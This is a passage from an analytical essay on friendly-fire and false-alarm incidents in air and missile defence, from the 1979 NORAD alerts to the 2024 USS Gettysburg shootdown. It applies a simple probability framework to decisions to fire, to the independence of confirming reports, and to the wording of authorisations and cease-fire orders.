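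A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the war. *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an Army information paper (Douglas, 2003), found that Patriot sites in Jordan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had not shared information about such anomalies. Soldiers also knew little about the settings loaded at startup or how they affected an air battle.

### The case for speed

Patriot's record against real missiles has to be weighed against all this. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Using evidence from other sensors, the Defense Science Board counted eight of the engagements as successes and judged the ninth a probable success. Postol had some reason to refuse to accept the Army's claims without data, since the Army had made exaggerated claims in 1991, but the board did not rely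 only on the crews' own reports.

The crews could not have saved those lives by waiting for certainty. In a timeline in Postol's slides, an Iraqi Al Samoud missile takes about three to four minutes from launch to impact, and a radar cannot detect it until it rises above the horizon. Before the war, intelligence officers had told crews to expect chemical warheads. Hawley accepts that many missiles at once could overwhelm people who insisted on approving each shot, but he objects to using the same mode when almost everything in the sky is friendly.

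It makes sense to vary the amount of checking with the situation, allowing automatic fire in a mass attack and requiring explicit consent when missiles are rare. This was difficult with Patriot in 2003 because its automatic mode had few points at which an operator could intervene without taking over the whole engagement.

### What changed after 2003

The quickest reform came after White's death, when the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. Every shot then needed specific permission, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get it. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule was never tested in that war. The Air Force still held engagement authority when Hawley reviewed Patriot again in 2017.

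Engineers also replaced the standby arrangement. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. While the control is on, an order to make a launcher ready, like the one that apparently killed White, no longer gives the system permission to fire.

The head of Britain's RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado to give a cockpit warning of any IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The Defense Science Board also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would help a jet whose IFF had failed without its crew noticing.

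Training proved harder to reform. In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, lost tracks, badly matched tracks and friendly-fire engagements were still far too frequent, and Army evaluators concluded that the job required more skill than the training standard provided. Hawley's team then ran a trial course, with good results, in which experienced operators coached crews through repeated, deliberate practice. Units got extra training equipment, but the teaching method, which his team considered more important, received little follow-up.

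By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of engagement decisions, and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Instructors were teaching crews to question the computer's labels. The new controls and restrictions lasted, but crews did not develop the expertise to use them well. Courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became proficient. In tests of new software, crews kept making the same kinds of error, especially when events departed from the script.

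More human control does not guarantee a correct identification either. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the matter blame at least one Kuwaiti fighter for the loss of three American F-15Es on 2 March 2026. All six airmen survived. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports a preliminary finding that an American pilot ejected from an F-16 near the strait on 4 December because of "incorrect targeting" by a US aircraft. Investigators have not yet published the cause.

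The Army has also tried to make its batteries less isolated. In August 2019 it connected two Sentinel radars, a Patriot radar and a Patriot launcher to one network. Operators used the Sentinels to build a combined track of a mock cruise missile beyond the Patriot radar's coverage, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. A network like this could have given the crew that fired on the Tornado the wider view of the airspace they lacked. But the test included only one Patriot radar, so it could not show how well the network would work with dozens of them interfering with one another.

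## Confirming with an independent source, or acting without one

Linking more radars gives a crew more reports of the same object. Whether those reports justify a shot depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and on how many separate observations the reports are based on.

### The threshold for firing

Let W be the cost of shooting a harmless aircraft, M the cost of letting a hostile one through, and p the probability that the target is hostile. Someone who fires risks W with a probability of 1 − p. Someone who holds fire risks M with a probability of p. Firing has the lower expected cost when:

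p × M > (1 − p) × W

which is the same as:

p > W / (W + M)

The probability of a hostile track needed to justify firing depends only on the ratio between the deaths from a wrong shot and the deaths from a missed attack. If a wrong shot would kill 300 people in an airliner and a missed attack would kill 100 people on the ground, the threshold is 300/400, or 75%. If the death tolls were swapped, it would be 25%.

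The formula assumes that a correct shot does no harm. If wreckage from a hostile aircraft would kill 50 people in a town, shooting it down saves 50 lives instead of 100, and the threshold rises to 300/350, or 86%.

Nobody can put exact numbers on these harms, and many people object to adding up lives at all. The formula is still useful for working out how a decision weighs them. An officer who would fire at a 50% chance of an attack is treating a missed attack as at least as bad as a wrong shot, and should be able to explain why.

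### Two reports, or one report twice

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an aircraft is hostile, or odds of 1 to 9. A report that is ten times more likely if the aircraft is hostile than if it is harmless raises the odds to 10 to 9, or 53%. A second, independent report of the same strength raises them to 100 to 9, or 92%. If the threshold for firing is 75%, the commander should hold fire after one report and shoot after two.

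If the second report merely repeats the first, it would have arrived whether or not the aircraft was hostile. It therefore adds no evidence, and the probability that the aircraft is hostile is still 53%. A commander who treats it as independent confirmation calculates 92% and fires.

Two sources are independent if, for a given target, an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. Two radars with the same software fault are not independent, even if they are 100 km apart.

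Often the commander can't tell whether a second report is just a copy of the first. Suppose each source reports "hostile" for 90% of hostile aircraft and 9% of harmless ones. If there is an even chance that the second report is a copy, it raises the probability that the aircraft is hostile only from 53% to 66%. To reach 75%, the chance of copying has to be below about 28%.

Shared networks make it hard to tell a repeated report from an independent one. On a data link, one unit normally reports each track on behalf of the others, so five ships can show the same symbol when only one radar is detecting the object. Voice calls and chat logs can repeat the report further, as they did with the false report of American 11. The captain of USS Sides gave weight to a label that had come over the link from the ship that was about to fire.

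The same mistake occurs when computers pass estimates in a loop. Unit A sends its estimate of a position to unit B, which merges it with its own track and sends the result back, and A then treats that result as new information. Averaging two independent estimates that are each off by about 100 m gives a typical error of 71 m. If both came from one measurement, the error is still 100 m, but the computer shows 71 m, or 50 m with four copies. Engineers can avoid this with a conservative merging rule called covariance intersection, which would leave the stated error at 100 m, but it would do so even if the two estimates were independent. To do better, the receiving computer needs a record of which sensor made each original detection, and when.

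The sensors used in American missile warning are independent because they detect different physical signals. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes satellites that detect the heat of a burning rocket motor and ground radars that then track the missile. Sunlight on a cloud can resemble a rocket motor in satellite data but gives no radar echo, while a dead satellite falling out of orbit gives an echo but has no burning motor.

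### What waiting is worth

The same losses can be used to measure the value of waiting for another report. The table gives the expected loss for three choices, assuming for now that the delay does no harm. It uses the source described above, which correctly identifies about 90% of hostile aircraft and mistakes about 9% of harmless ones for hostile.

| Chance that the target is hostile | Fire now | Never fire | Wait for one more independent report |
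|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 142 | 53 | 18 |
| 92% | 25 | 92 | 11 |

Even at 92%, well above the threshold, waiting is better than firing as long as the chance of losing the shot by waiting is below about one in six.

In practice this means comparing the time left to decide with the time a check would take. An aircraft 60 km from a city and flying towards it at 200 m/s, for example, will be within 10 km in 250 seconds. If the defenders must hit it before then, and the order takes 30 seconds to pass and the missile 40 seconds to fly, the commander has three minutes to decide. A fighter that needs four minutes to reach the aircraft will be too late to help. A telephone call to the air traffic centre might take one minute, so the commander should make it before deciding. The radar will sweep the aircraft 18 more times in those three minutes, but if a software fault has mislabelled the aircraft,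 all 18 sweeps may repeat the mistake.

On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the US West Coast reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile due to land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The duty officer at the Pentagon considered bringing the defense secretary and Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, into the call. He decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Brzezinski's military assistant, who was on the call, described it to him in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). Odom had spent the call wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", and noted that he could have put the President on the line at once, but only with data too uncertain to act on.

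Waiting also helps when the object is real but its destination is uncertain. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles from a submarine near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. Early in a flight, a computer can only predict a fan-shaped area where the missile might land, and for one missile that area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a White House memo published by the National Security Archive, an emergency conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka.

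### The test data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines, because simulated test data had got into the live warning computers. The attack also appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles. All the screens were showing the output of one computer system. But because the attack appeared in more than one place, it did not look like a local glitch, as Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

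Officers used the warning sensors to determine that the reported attack was false. Some of the sensors sent data directly to the command posts as well as through NORAD. The satellites had detected no launches and the radars had found no missiles. Because both were working normally, this was good evidence against an attack. According to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account to Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), doubts first arose at SAC and the Pentagon within 60 seconds, and officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

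That figure is in dispute. According to a later posting by the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". If so, NORAD was still wrong after the other command posts had seen that there was no attack. Brown also had reason to reassure the President. A note in the State Department's *National Security Policy* records that Brzezinski's deputy complained it was "not possible to figure out what happened" from Brown's memo. Carter wrote on his copy that someone should have told him immediately.

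NORAD never fully explained the failure. Software that simulated an attack had somehow moved from a test into the live display, according to National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which corrects early press reports that a member of staff had loaded the wrong tape. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the fault and that the cause might have been a person, a computer or both. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm, but was told there was no money. Without having established the cause, it then moved its testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

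### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles, and then 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any missiles. Six minutes after the first warning, SAC's screen added 2,020 land-based missiles. After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's screen also began to show an attack, but with different numbers.

A 46-cent chip had failed in equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending the other command posts a blank attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos at random. NORAD's own screen stayed clear because it got its data by another route, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending.

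According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers were convinced the alarm was false because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in an attack, and the displays differed between command posts. The problem was easier to spot in June than in November because a random fault gave each command post a different error, whereas in November all the screens had repeated the same one. Officers suspected a false alarm from the start, but the formal conference lasted until 32 minutes after the first display, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 6 June the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. NORAD rejected the data almost at once, and SAC stood its crews down after 17 minutes.

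Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recounted that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. Brzezinski had decided to wait for confirmation before calling the President. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call, Odom told him that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), who heads the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. June fits better, since the false display that day appeared at about that hour and its 200 and 2,020 missiles add up to roughly 2,200.

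Within two minutes, SAC had sent bomber crews to start their engines, without waiting for confirmation. The threshold formula supports this because it gives a separate threshold for each action. If starting engines for nothing does 1 unit of harm and losing the bombers on the ground does 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%. Starting engines, unlike launching a missile, is also reversible, and SAC later shut them down.

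Starting the engines would be much riskier in a crisis, however, because Soviet officers might see the American alert and start one of their own. When journalists asked about this possibility in 1980, a defence official could give no assurance that it would not happen. After June the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued procedures for confirming a warning before forces moved. SAC's duty officer also had orders, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

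Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to launching a nuclear war. GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true, since the senators were writing about missiles and GAO's phrase also covers lesser steps. The political scientist Scott Sagan makes a stronger criticism. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that the same false data might have had a worse outcome during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Either would have raised the starting probability of an attack, and a test would also have given the sensors something real to detect.

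Officers who see many false alarms may also dismiss a real one. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences on detections of possible threats to North America, and none of the detections was an attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began while they were looking for the source of stray data. They also recommended keeping the people who decide whether an attack is under way separate from those who respond to it.

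### Petrov's judgement, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He could not launch anything himself, but his report would shape what they believed.

Petrov had no independent source when he reported a false alarm, because Soviet radars could not detect missiles still beyond the horizon. He reasoned that the Americans would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system, which was new. He later said he had thought the chances were about even that the attack was real. By his account, he could be sure only after 23 minutes, when no missiles had arrived. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently looked like rocket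 flames.

The five launch reports all came from the satellite system, so they were much weaker evidence than five independent reports would have been. Their small number was evidence against an attack. If a real first strike would begin with about five missiles 1% of the time, and a fault would produce about five reports 50% of the time, then seeing five divides the odds of an attack rather than a fault by 50.

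This kind of reasoning is only as reliable as the expectation behind it. An enemy might fire a few missiles first to destroy the command posts, in which case Petrov would have been wrong. Such expectations also misled the crew of USS Vincennes. The radars provided better evidence than Petrov's judgement could, but only later. His judgement was valuable because it kept the decision open until that evidence arrived.

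### The governor's aircraft, 2004

On 9 June 2004 a small aircraft with a broken transponder was flying Governor Ernie Fletcher of Kentucky to Washington for President Ronald Reagan's funeral. FAA controllers knew which aircraft it was. The pilot was in continuous contact with them and following his assigned flight plan, according to AOPA, a lobby group for private pilots. The rules barred aircraft without working transponders from the area, but controllers let this one continue and entered its identity in their radar system by hand.

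Officials at the centre coordinating the capital's air security saw an unidentified aircraft heading for the city, and police evacuated the Capitol. *Plane That Caused Capitol Evacuation Nearly Shot Down* (Hsu, 2004) reported, citing two officials briefed on the incident, that NORAD's top general was on the telephone, ready to order an F-16 to fire. But officials told CBS News (*DC False Alarm Worries Officials*) that the fighters never got into a position to fire under the Pentagon's rules. The general may therefore have been preparing an order that the pilots could not carry out.

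The F-16 pilot could not identify the aircraft by sight because cloud hid it, according to AVweb, an aviation news service. The alarm ended only when the aircraft turned to land at Reagan National Airport. By then it was so close that the defenders would have had almost no time to act if it had been hostile. The controllers who were talking to the aircraft's pilot could have identified it much earlier.

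The sources disagree about why what the controllers knew did not reach the centre. CBS News reports that the centre used a different radar system, which did not show the identity that controllers had entered manually. AVweb blames a civilian contractor who overlooked the tags on the screen. The FAA and the centre now see the same radar picture, which would fix the mismatch between systems but would not stop someone overlooking a tag. Government Executive's *Lawmakers question Washington-area air security measures* (2004) reports that the chairman of a House hearing also blamed poor training and a failure to follow procedures.

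A shared picture would have spread the correct identity in 2004, but it would spread a wrong one just as fast, and two agencies looking at the same display no longer provide a check on each other. The centre lacked the controllers' radio contact with the pilot, which did not depend on radar.

Checks worked better on 11 May 2005, when a Cessna strayed into the same airspace. According to an FAA official's testimony, *The May 11 Incident That Led to the Evacuation* (Cirillo, 2005), the agencies noticed the aircraft at 11:28, about 44 miles from Reagan National, and controllers confirmed that it had no flight plan and was not talking to them. A helicopter and then two F-16s intercepted it, and their crews could see that it was a single-engined light aircraft. At noon the Pentagon authorised warning flares. The Cessna's pilots finally answered by radio and turned west, and the White House gave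 the all-clear at 12:14.

Visual contact showed that the aircraft was a light Cessna, which can do far less damage than an airliner. Its pilots' intentions were still unknown, but failing to stop a hostile Cessna would do less harm, so there was more reason to keep trying flares and the radio.

### The Black Hawks, 1994

Looking at the target is usually the best independent check on a radar track, but it can fail even in clear weather. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, misidentified them and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board.

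The F-15s were patrolling a no-fly zone, and their pilots believed no friendly aircraft would be there before them. Their IFF queries did not get the replies they expected, partly because the Black Hawks were using a code meant for outside the zone. The lead pilot made a fast pass and reported Hinds, Soviet-built attack helicopters that Iraq flew. At that speed, the American flags on the fuselages did not help identify the helicopters. The Black Hawks had extra fuel tanks on stub wings, which made their outline somewhat like a Hind's, and the pilots had little training in recognising helicopters.

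The lead pilot then asked his wingman to confirm the identification. The wingman answered "tally two", which the lead pilot took as agreement. The wingman later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. The lead pilot's question had already supplied the answer, so even a clear "yes" would have been weaker evidence than a description from someone who had not heard the word "Hind".

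A better source was available from the crew of the American radar aircraft controlling the area. They had been in contact with the Black Hawks that morning and had tracked them as friendly, but nobody on board warned the fighters. The fighter pilots fired about eight minutes after their first radar contact. They had no need to hurry, because the helicopters were slow and posed little danger to them, and another pass would hardly have reduced their chance of a shot.

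## Passing the order, and stopping it

The crew of the radar aircraft over Iraq could have saved the Black Hawks with one radio call to the fighters. Whoever orders an attack should make such calls easy by telling everyone involved what the decision is based on and who can reverse it.

### What an authorisation should carry

Suppose the officer in charge of air defence for a group of ships allows one of them to fire at an approaching aircraft. The failures described so far suggest six things that the message should include:

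| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Which track | "Track 7021, 40 miles east of you, at 9,000 feet" |
| The evidence | "Your radar and ours, no IFF reply, nobody has seen it" |
| When a sensor last observed it | "Last radar return 14:02:10" |
| Conditions | "Only if it keeps heading for the carrier" |
| Expiry | "Valid until 14:05" |
| Who can cancel | "Me or the carrier's watch officer, on this circuit" |

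Including the position in the message guards against a reused or misheard track number. Including the evidence helps the crew notice when they know something the officer did not. If the message includes "no IFF reply" and the ship has just received one, the crew can see that the permission was based on old information.

Software can supply much of this information. The US Army required the control software for JLENS, a system of radars on tethered balloons, to show operators which sources had contributed to a shared track, what the tracked object threatened and how soon it would arrive. The requirements appear in *JLENS Product Release Apr2015.4* (2015), which the privacy group EPIC published.

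A condition is useful only if the person firing can check it. An instruction to hold fire on seeing a friendly signal light, for example, does not work if the aircraft's sensors cannot detect the light. On 9 June 2014 an American B-1B bomber supporting troops in eastern Afghanistan killed five US soldiers and an Afghan. One cause was that the controller directing the strike was wrong about what the bomber's targeting system could do, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Poor Communications, JTAC's Mistake Led to Friendly Fire Deaths*.

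The expiry time matters because the evidence ages while people pass the order along. Suppose a commander approves an attack when the target is 90% likely to be hostile, and the threshold for firing is 75%. Suppose also that each minute brings a 5% chance of a change that makes the attack wrong, such as the target landing or another aircraft taking its place on the track. After t minutes without new evidence, the probability that the attack is still right is:

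0.90 × 0.95^t

This falls below 75% after about three and a half minutes, so the approval should last three minutes. The 5% is a guess, and a commander would choose a higher figure near a busy airport. With the same numbers, an order that took 16 minutes to arrive would have a 40% chance of still being right. The order in 2001 took at least that long.

### Approving and firing

Once someone has approved an attack on an object, the person who fires has to decide whether the approval still applies. They need to check that the radar has detected the object since the approval, that it is still on the same unbroken track, that no source has since called it friendly, that the conditions are still met, and that there is time left. If any check fails, the crew should go back to whoever approved the attack.

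Sometimes there is no time to go back and confirm the order. A missile flying at 290 m/s that first appears 30 km away arrives in about 100 seconds. On a ship under attack, the captain may approve and order the shot at the same time, so the second check has to come from someone else in the room who is willing to object.

A cancellation has to reach everyone who received the order. If it passes through four people and each relays it correctly 95% of the time, it fails to arrive about 19% of the time. An expiry time is a useful backup because the order then lapses even if the cancellation never arrives.

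People also need to know whether a superior's silence means they may fire. Orders can treat silence as a refusal, as they did for the Iranian operator who fired at PS752 without approval. In air defence, navies often use "command by negation" instead, under which a subordinate acts on the commander's general intent unless a superior objects. This is faster, but the attack goes ahead if the superior is distracted or the radio fails.

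Self-defence complicates any stop order. On 17 April 2002 an American F-16 pilot over Afghanistan saw gunfire from the ground and asked to fire back. A controller told him to hold fire. He then declared that he was acting in self-defence and dropped a bomb on Canadian soldiers who had been training, killing four and injuring eight. *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident* (Kozaryn, 2002) reports that a coalition board blamed poor flight discipline by the two pilots in the formation, with failings in their command as a contributing factor. The controller's order forbade the shot but did not include the explanation "friendly troops training", which would have given the pilot reason to doubt that he was under attack.

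### USS Gettysburg before the shots

In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman's group, which was in the Red Sea fighting the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Late on 21 December UTC (22 December locally), Gettysburg fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18s that its crew had mistaken for anti-ship cruise missiles. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected safely, and the other narrowly missed the second jet. Gettysburg's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it. The US Navy released a redacted version of its investigation in December 2025.

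*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an analysis by an Indian Air Force officer, describes how the strike group divided its air defence. Gettysburg's captain controlled the ships' missiles, while an officer aboard Truman controlled the fighters. Both worked under command by negation, so each had to know what the other was doing.

The cruiser's crew knew little about that night's plan. They had not helped plan Truman's first strikes on Houthi positions, and had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing. According to Shukla, the slides left out the plan for the defending fighters, the zones where fighters and missiles might both engage, and the ranges for handing targets over. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the ship had also been with the strike group for only seven of the previous 45 days,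 and that a ten-day joint exercise was cut to two days for lack of a refuelling ship.

The Houthis responded to the strikes with drones and missiles sooner than expected, and commanders sent some of the strike jets to help defend the ships. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the change surprised him, and he called his superiors to raise concerns. By 21:51 all the strike aircraft were back on the carrier. Some fighters, the jets refuelling them and an E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft were still flying, but people on Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, according to Air Force Times. Someone may have taken a true report that the strike aircraft were back to mean that all aircraft were.

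The crew's equipment should have enabled them to correct that belief, but several parts of it were unreliable. Each jet broadcasts its position and identity over Link 16, which had gone down at about 18:00. It came back just after 21:00, more than two hours before the shots, so the outage alone does not explain them. The investigators also found that the link had been working noticeably worse for weeks, and they listed a problem with the messages that carry friendly positions.

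IFF was in worse condition. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, crew members described old replies that stayed on the screen, replies in Mode 5 (the current encrypted mode) that did not appear, and replies that the computer failed to match with tracks from the ships' shared radar network. In the week before the shootdown, the watch officer's logbook recorded an average of 11 Mode 5 failures a day. IFF failed five more times in the last five hours. Each time, the crew reset it and did not report the failure, although the strike group's standing orders called for fully working IFF on every American ship.

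Then the crew changed shifts. The new operators did not know that IFF was faulty, according to The Washington Times (2025), so they could misjudge what a missing reply meant. Suppose a track is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet, and that a missile never replies. If IFF fails to get a reply from one friendly jet in 20, a missing reply makes a missile 95% likely. If it fails for half of them, the figure is only 67%. A crew who assumed the lower failure rate when the higher one was true would be far too confident that the track was a missile.

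Gettysburg's radar coverage was also reduced. The ship's helicopter was landing, and the crew had to cut the radar's output in some directions to avoid harming the helicopter. They restored full coverage only shortly before the shots. The Hawkeye overhead could not reliably cover the missing areas because its own radar was malfunctioning.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, suggests how this gap led the crew to misidentify the jet in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a February 2025 Station HYPO essay. He writes that at least one operator had received a friendly Mode 5 reply from the jet before the radar coverage was cut. When the radar picked up the jet again, someone labelled it an incoming missile. If so, the crew had identified the jet correctly and then lost the identification along with the track. Eyer relied on people familiar with the case and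 wrote before the Navy released its findings, but those findings confirm the reduced coverage and the IFF faults.

Eyer also explains why an automatic safeguard did not help. Aegis sends an IFF query before any missile launch and blocks the shot if it gets a friendly Mode 5 reply. Without a reply, it permits the shot, so if a friendly jet's reply gets lost inside the ship's own computers, Aegis permits firing on the jet as it would on a missile.

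### Two launches in 40 seconds

At 23:23 Gettysburg detected two tracks, which its screens showed as "unknown". The captain and two of his officers were involved in the decision to fire. About a minute after the detection, the ship announced by radio, "XW this is G, engaging track GB121 with birds, over". ("Birds" are surface-to-air missiles.) It fired one missile, then another at the second jet about 40 seconds later. Shukla puts the first launch at 23:24, while Air Force Times puts both launches between 23:25 and 23:26.

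Listeners on the carrier learned from the call which track number the ship was attacking and with what weapon. They did not hear where the track was, what evidence the crew had, or that IFF had been failing all evening. To object before the first launch, they had to look up track GB121, see that it was a jet coming in to land, and get through on the radio, probably within seconds.

The carrier's approach controllers already knew about the first jet because its crew had checked in with them. It was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots, with the second jet five nautical miles behind at about 5,000 feet. Most anti-ship cruise missiles fly faster, at around 500 knots, and close to the water. The investigators concluded that the decision was wrong given all the information available to the captain, calling it "neither reasonable nor prudent".

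The first crew saw the launch and assumed the missile was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected. The second crew watched the explosion, saw another missile coming, and switched on their afterburners. The pilot had a hand on the ejection handle but waited, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

Reports differ on why the missile missed. The Associated Press' *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* reports that the ship stopped it shortly before impact, and The Washington Times reports that it "deactivated". Shukla credits the pilot's manoeuvre. The crew said that the missile's motor burned out before it passed them, but missiles of this type normally coast for part of their flight, so the burnout does not show whether the ship stopped it. Both explanations could be partly true. Most versions of the SM-2,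 the missile involved, need the ship's radar to illuminate the target in the last seconds. If someone on board had switched off the illumination, the missile would probably have missed a jet that was also accelerating. The cause matters because a deliberate stop would mean that somebody on Gettysburg had recognised the mistake within about a minute.

A third aircraft, the ship's helicopter, was in danger. It was still approaching the deck, and nobody had warned its crew that the ship was about to fire. The flash of the first launch overwhelmed their night-vision goggles. The ship's crew waved the helicopter off to one side but did not order it to get clear, and they fired again while it was close by.

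### Five minutes without a cease-fire

The first sign on the carrier that something was wrong came at 23:25, when the strike group's staff lawyer noticed blue symbols, which mark friendly aircraft, on what people had been treating as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us."

The battle watch captain, who was supervising the battle for the strike group's admiral, had the authority to stop Gettysburg. According to the investigation, as quoted by Air Force Times, the battle watch captain gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the engagement was first reported. Meanwhile, word was spreading among the staff that this might be friendly fire. TWZ reports that Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Eyer writes that someone on the carrier also said on the air defence circuit that the jet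 was friendly, but did not repeat it forcefully enough for others to notice.

An order prompted by the lawyer's discovery probably could not have saved the first jet, unless the crew could still divert or destroy the missile. An order within seconds might have prevented the second launch. After that, the delay mattered mainly for the third jet. At one launch every 40 seconds, five minutes allows seven more launches after the first. Public accounts do not explain why the crew held their fire on the third jet, but it was not because of an order from the battle watch captain.

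The wording of a stop order also matters once a missile is in the air. In American air defence, "cease fire" traditionally allows missiles already in flight to continue to their targets, while "hold fire" requires crews to stop those missiles too if they can. Someone who shouts "cease fire" to save a jet may therefore fail to stop a missile already flying towards it.

The battle watch captain had some reason to hesitate. The Houthis had been attacking for hours, and a general cease-fire could have let a real missile through. "Stop shooting at us" did not include a track number or call sign. But a stop order can be limited to one track, and the lawyer had seen which track was friendly. "Hold fire, GB121, friendly" would have left the ships free to shoot at everything else.

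Only a few people should be able to approve an attack, but it makes sense to let anyone with evidence against it pause fire on a single track. A mistaken pause wastes time, and an enemy might imitate the call to pause on an open frequency, but the risk seems acceptable on a secure circuit. A 15-second pause to check uses about a seventh of the time available against the missile in the earlier example.

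Under command by negation, the lawyer's doubt had no effect until someone with authority turned it into an order. The cruiser had a similar problem. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for not voicing concerns and for relying too much on the ship's technology. According to Eyer, an operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report got stuck in the computer system. The captain might have heard if the operator had shouted across the room.

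Shukla argues that command by negation suits forces whose systems all work, and that the known faults in IFF and the data link called for tighter control. This is mostly right, although asking permission for every shot would have been slow when missiles and drones were arriving for hours. A narrower rule might have been enough, such as requiring the ship to ask the carrier about any unknown track near the landing path while IFF was unreliable. But the strike group did not know about the latest IFF failures, so its commanders had no reason to impose such a rule.

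### The software fault and the repairs

The official summary of the case, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives three causes: too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (meaning subordinates did not challenge the decision firmly enough), and poor cohesion across the strike group. The summary does not mention the equipment.

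On the day of the release, however, a senior Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault affected the Navy's surface ships generally. The problem was in how IFF worked with other systems. The Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident to correct deficiencies in Aegis and had started 15 training initiatives. The officer said the software work was still under way, according to TWZ.

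Eyer had made a more serious allegation ten months earlier. He wrote that the Navy had rushed out Gettysburg's identification program, and that the program sometimes delayed IFF replies, reports of radar emissions, and the positions that friendly aircraft broadcast. The ship's crew did not know about these faults. The Navy has confirmed the IFF problem but not that it rushed the program. If Eyer is right about all three delays, a single program was holding up evidence that the crew would have thought of as independent, so the absence of all three signals would have been little better evidence that an aircraft was not friendly than the absence of one.

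The repairs should make a missing reply more informative. They would not have shown Gettysburg's crew which aircraft were still flying, and they do not make a shot easier to stop. The Navy has not said publicly whether it changed who may call a cease-fire, or how. Shukla reports that after the shootdown the strike group cut its flying sharply and adopted more restrictive air defence procedures, so the mistake also reduced its ability to fight.

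### Kuwait, March 2026

Three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. US Central Command said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

The statement did not specify whether the shots came from the ground or the air. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that, by the next day, people familiar with the case no longer thought ground fire was the most likely explanation. This fits the suspicion, mentioned earlier, that a Kuwaiti fighter fired the shots. It was unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on.

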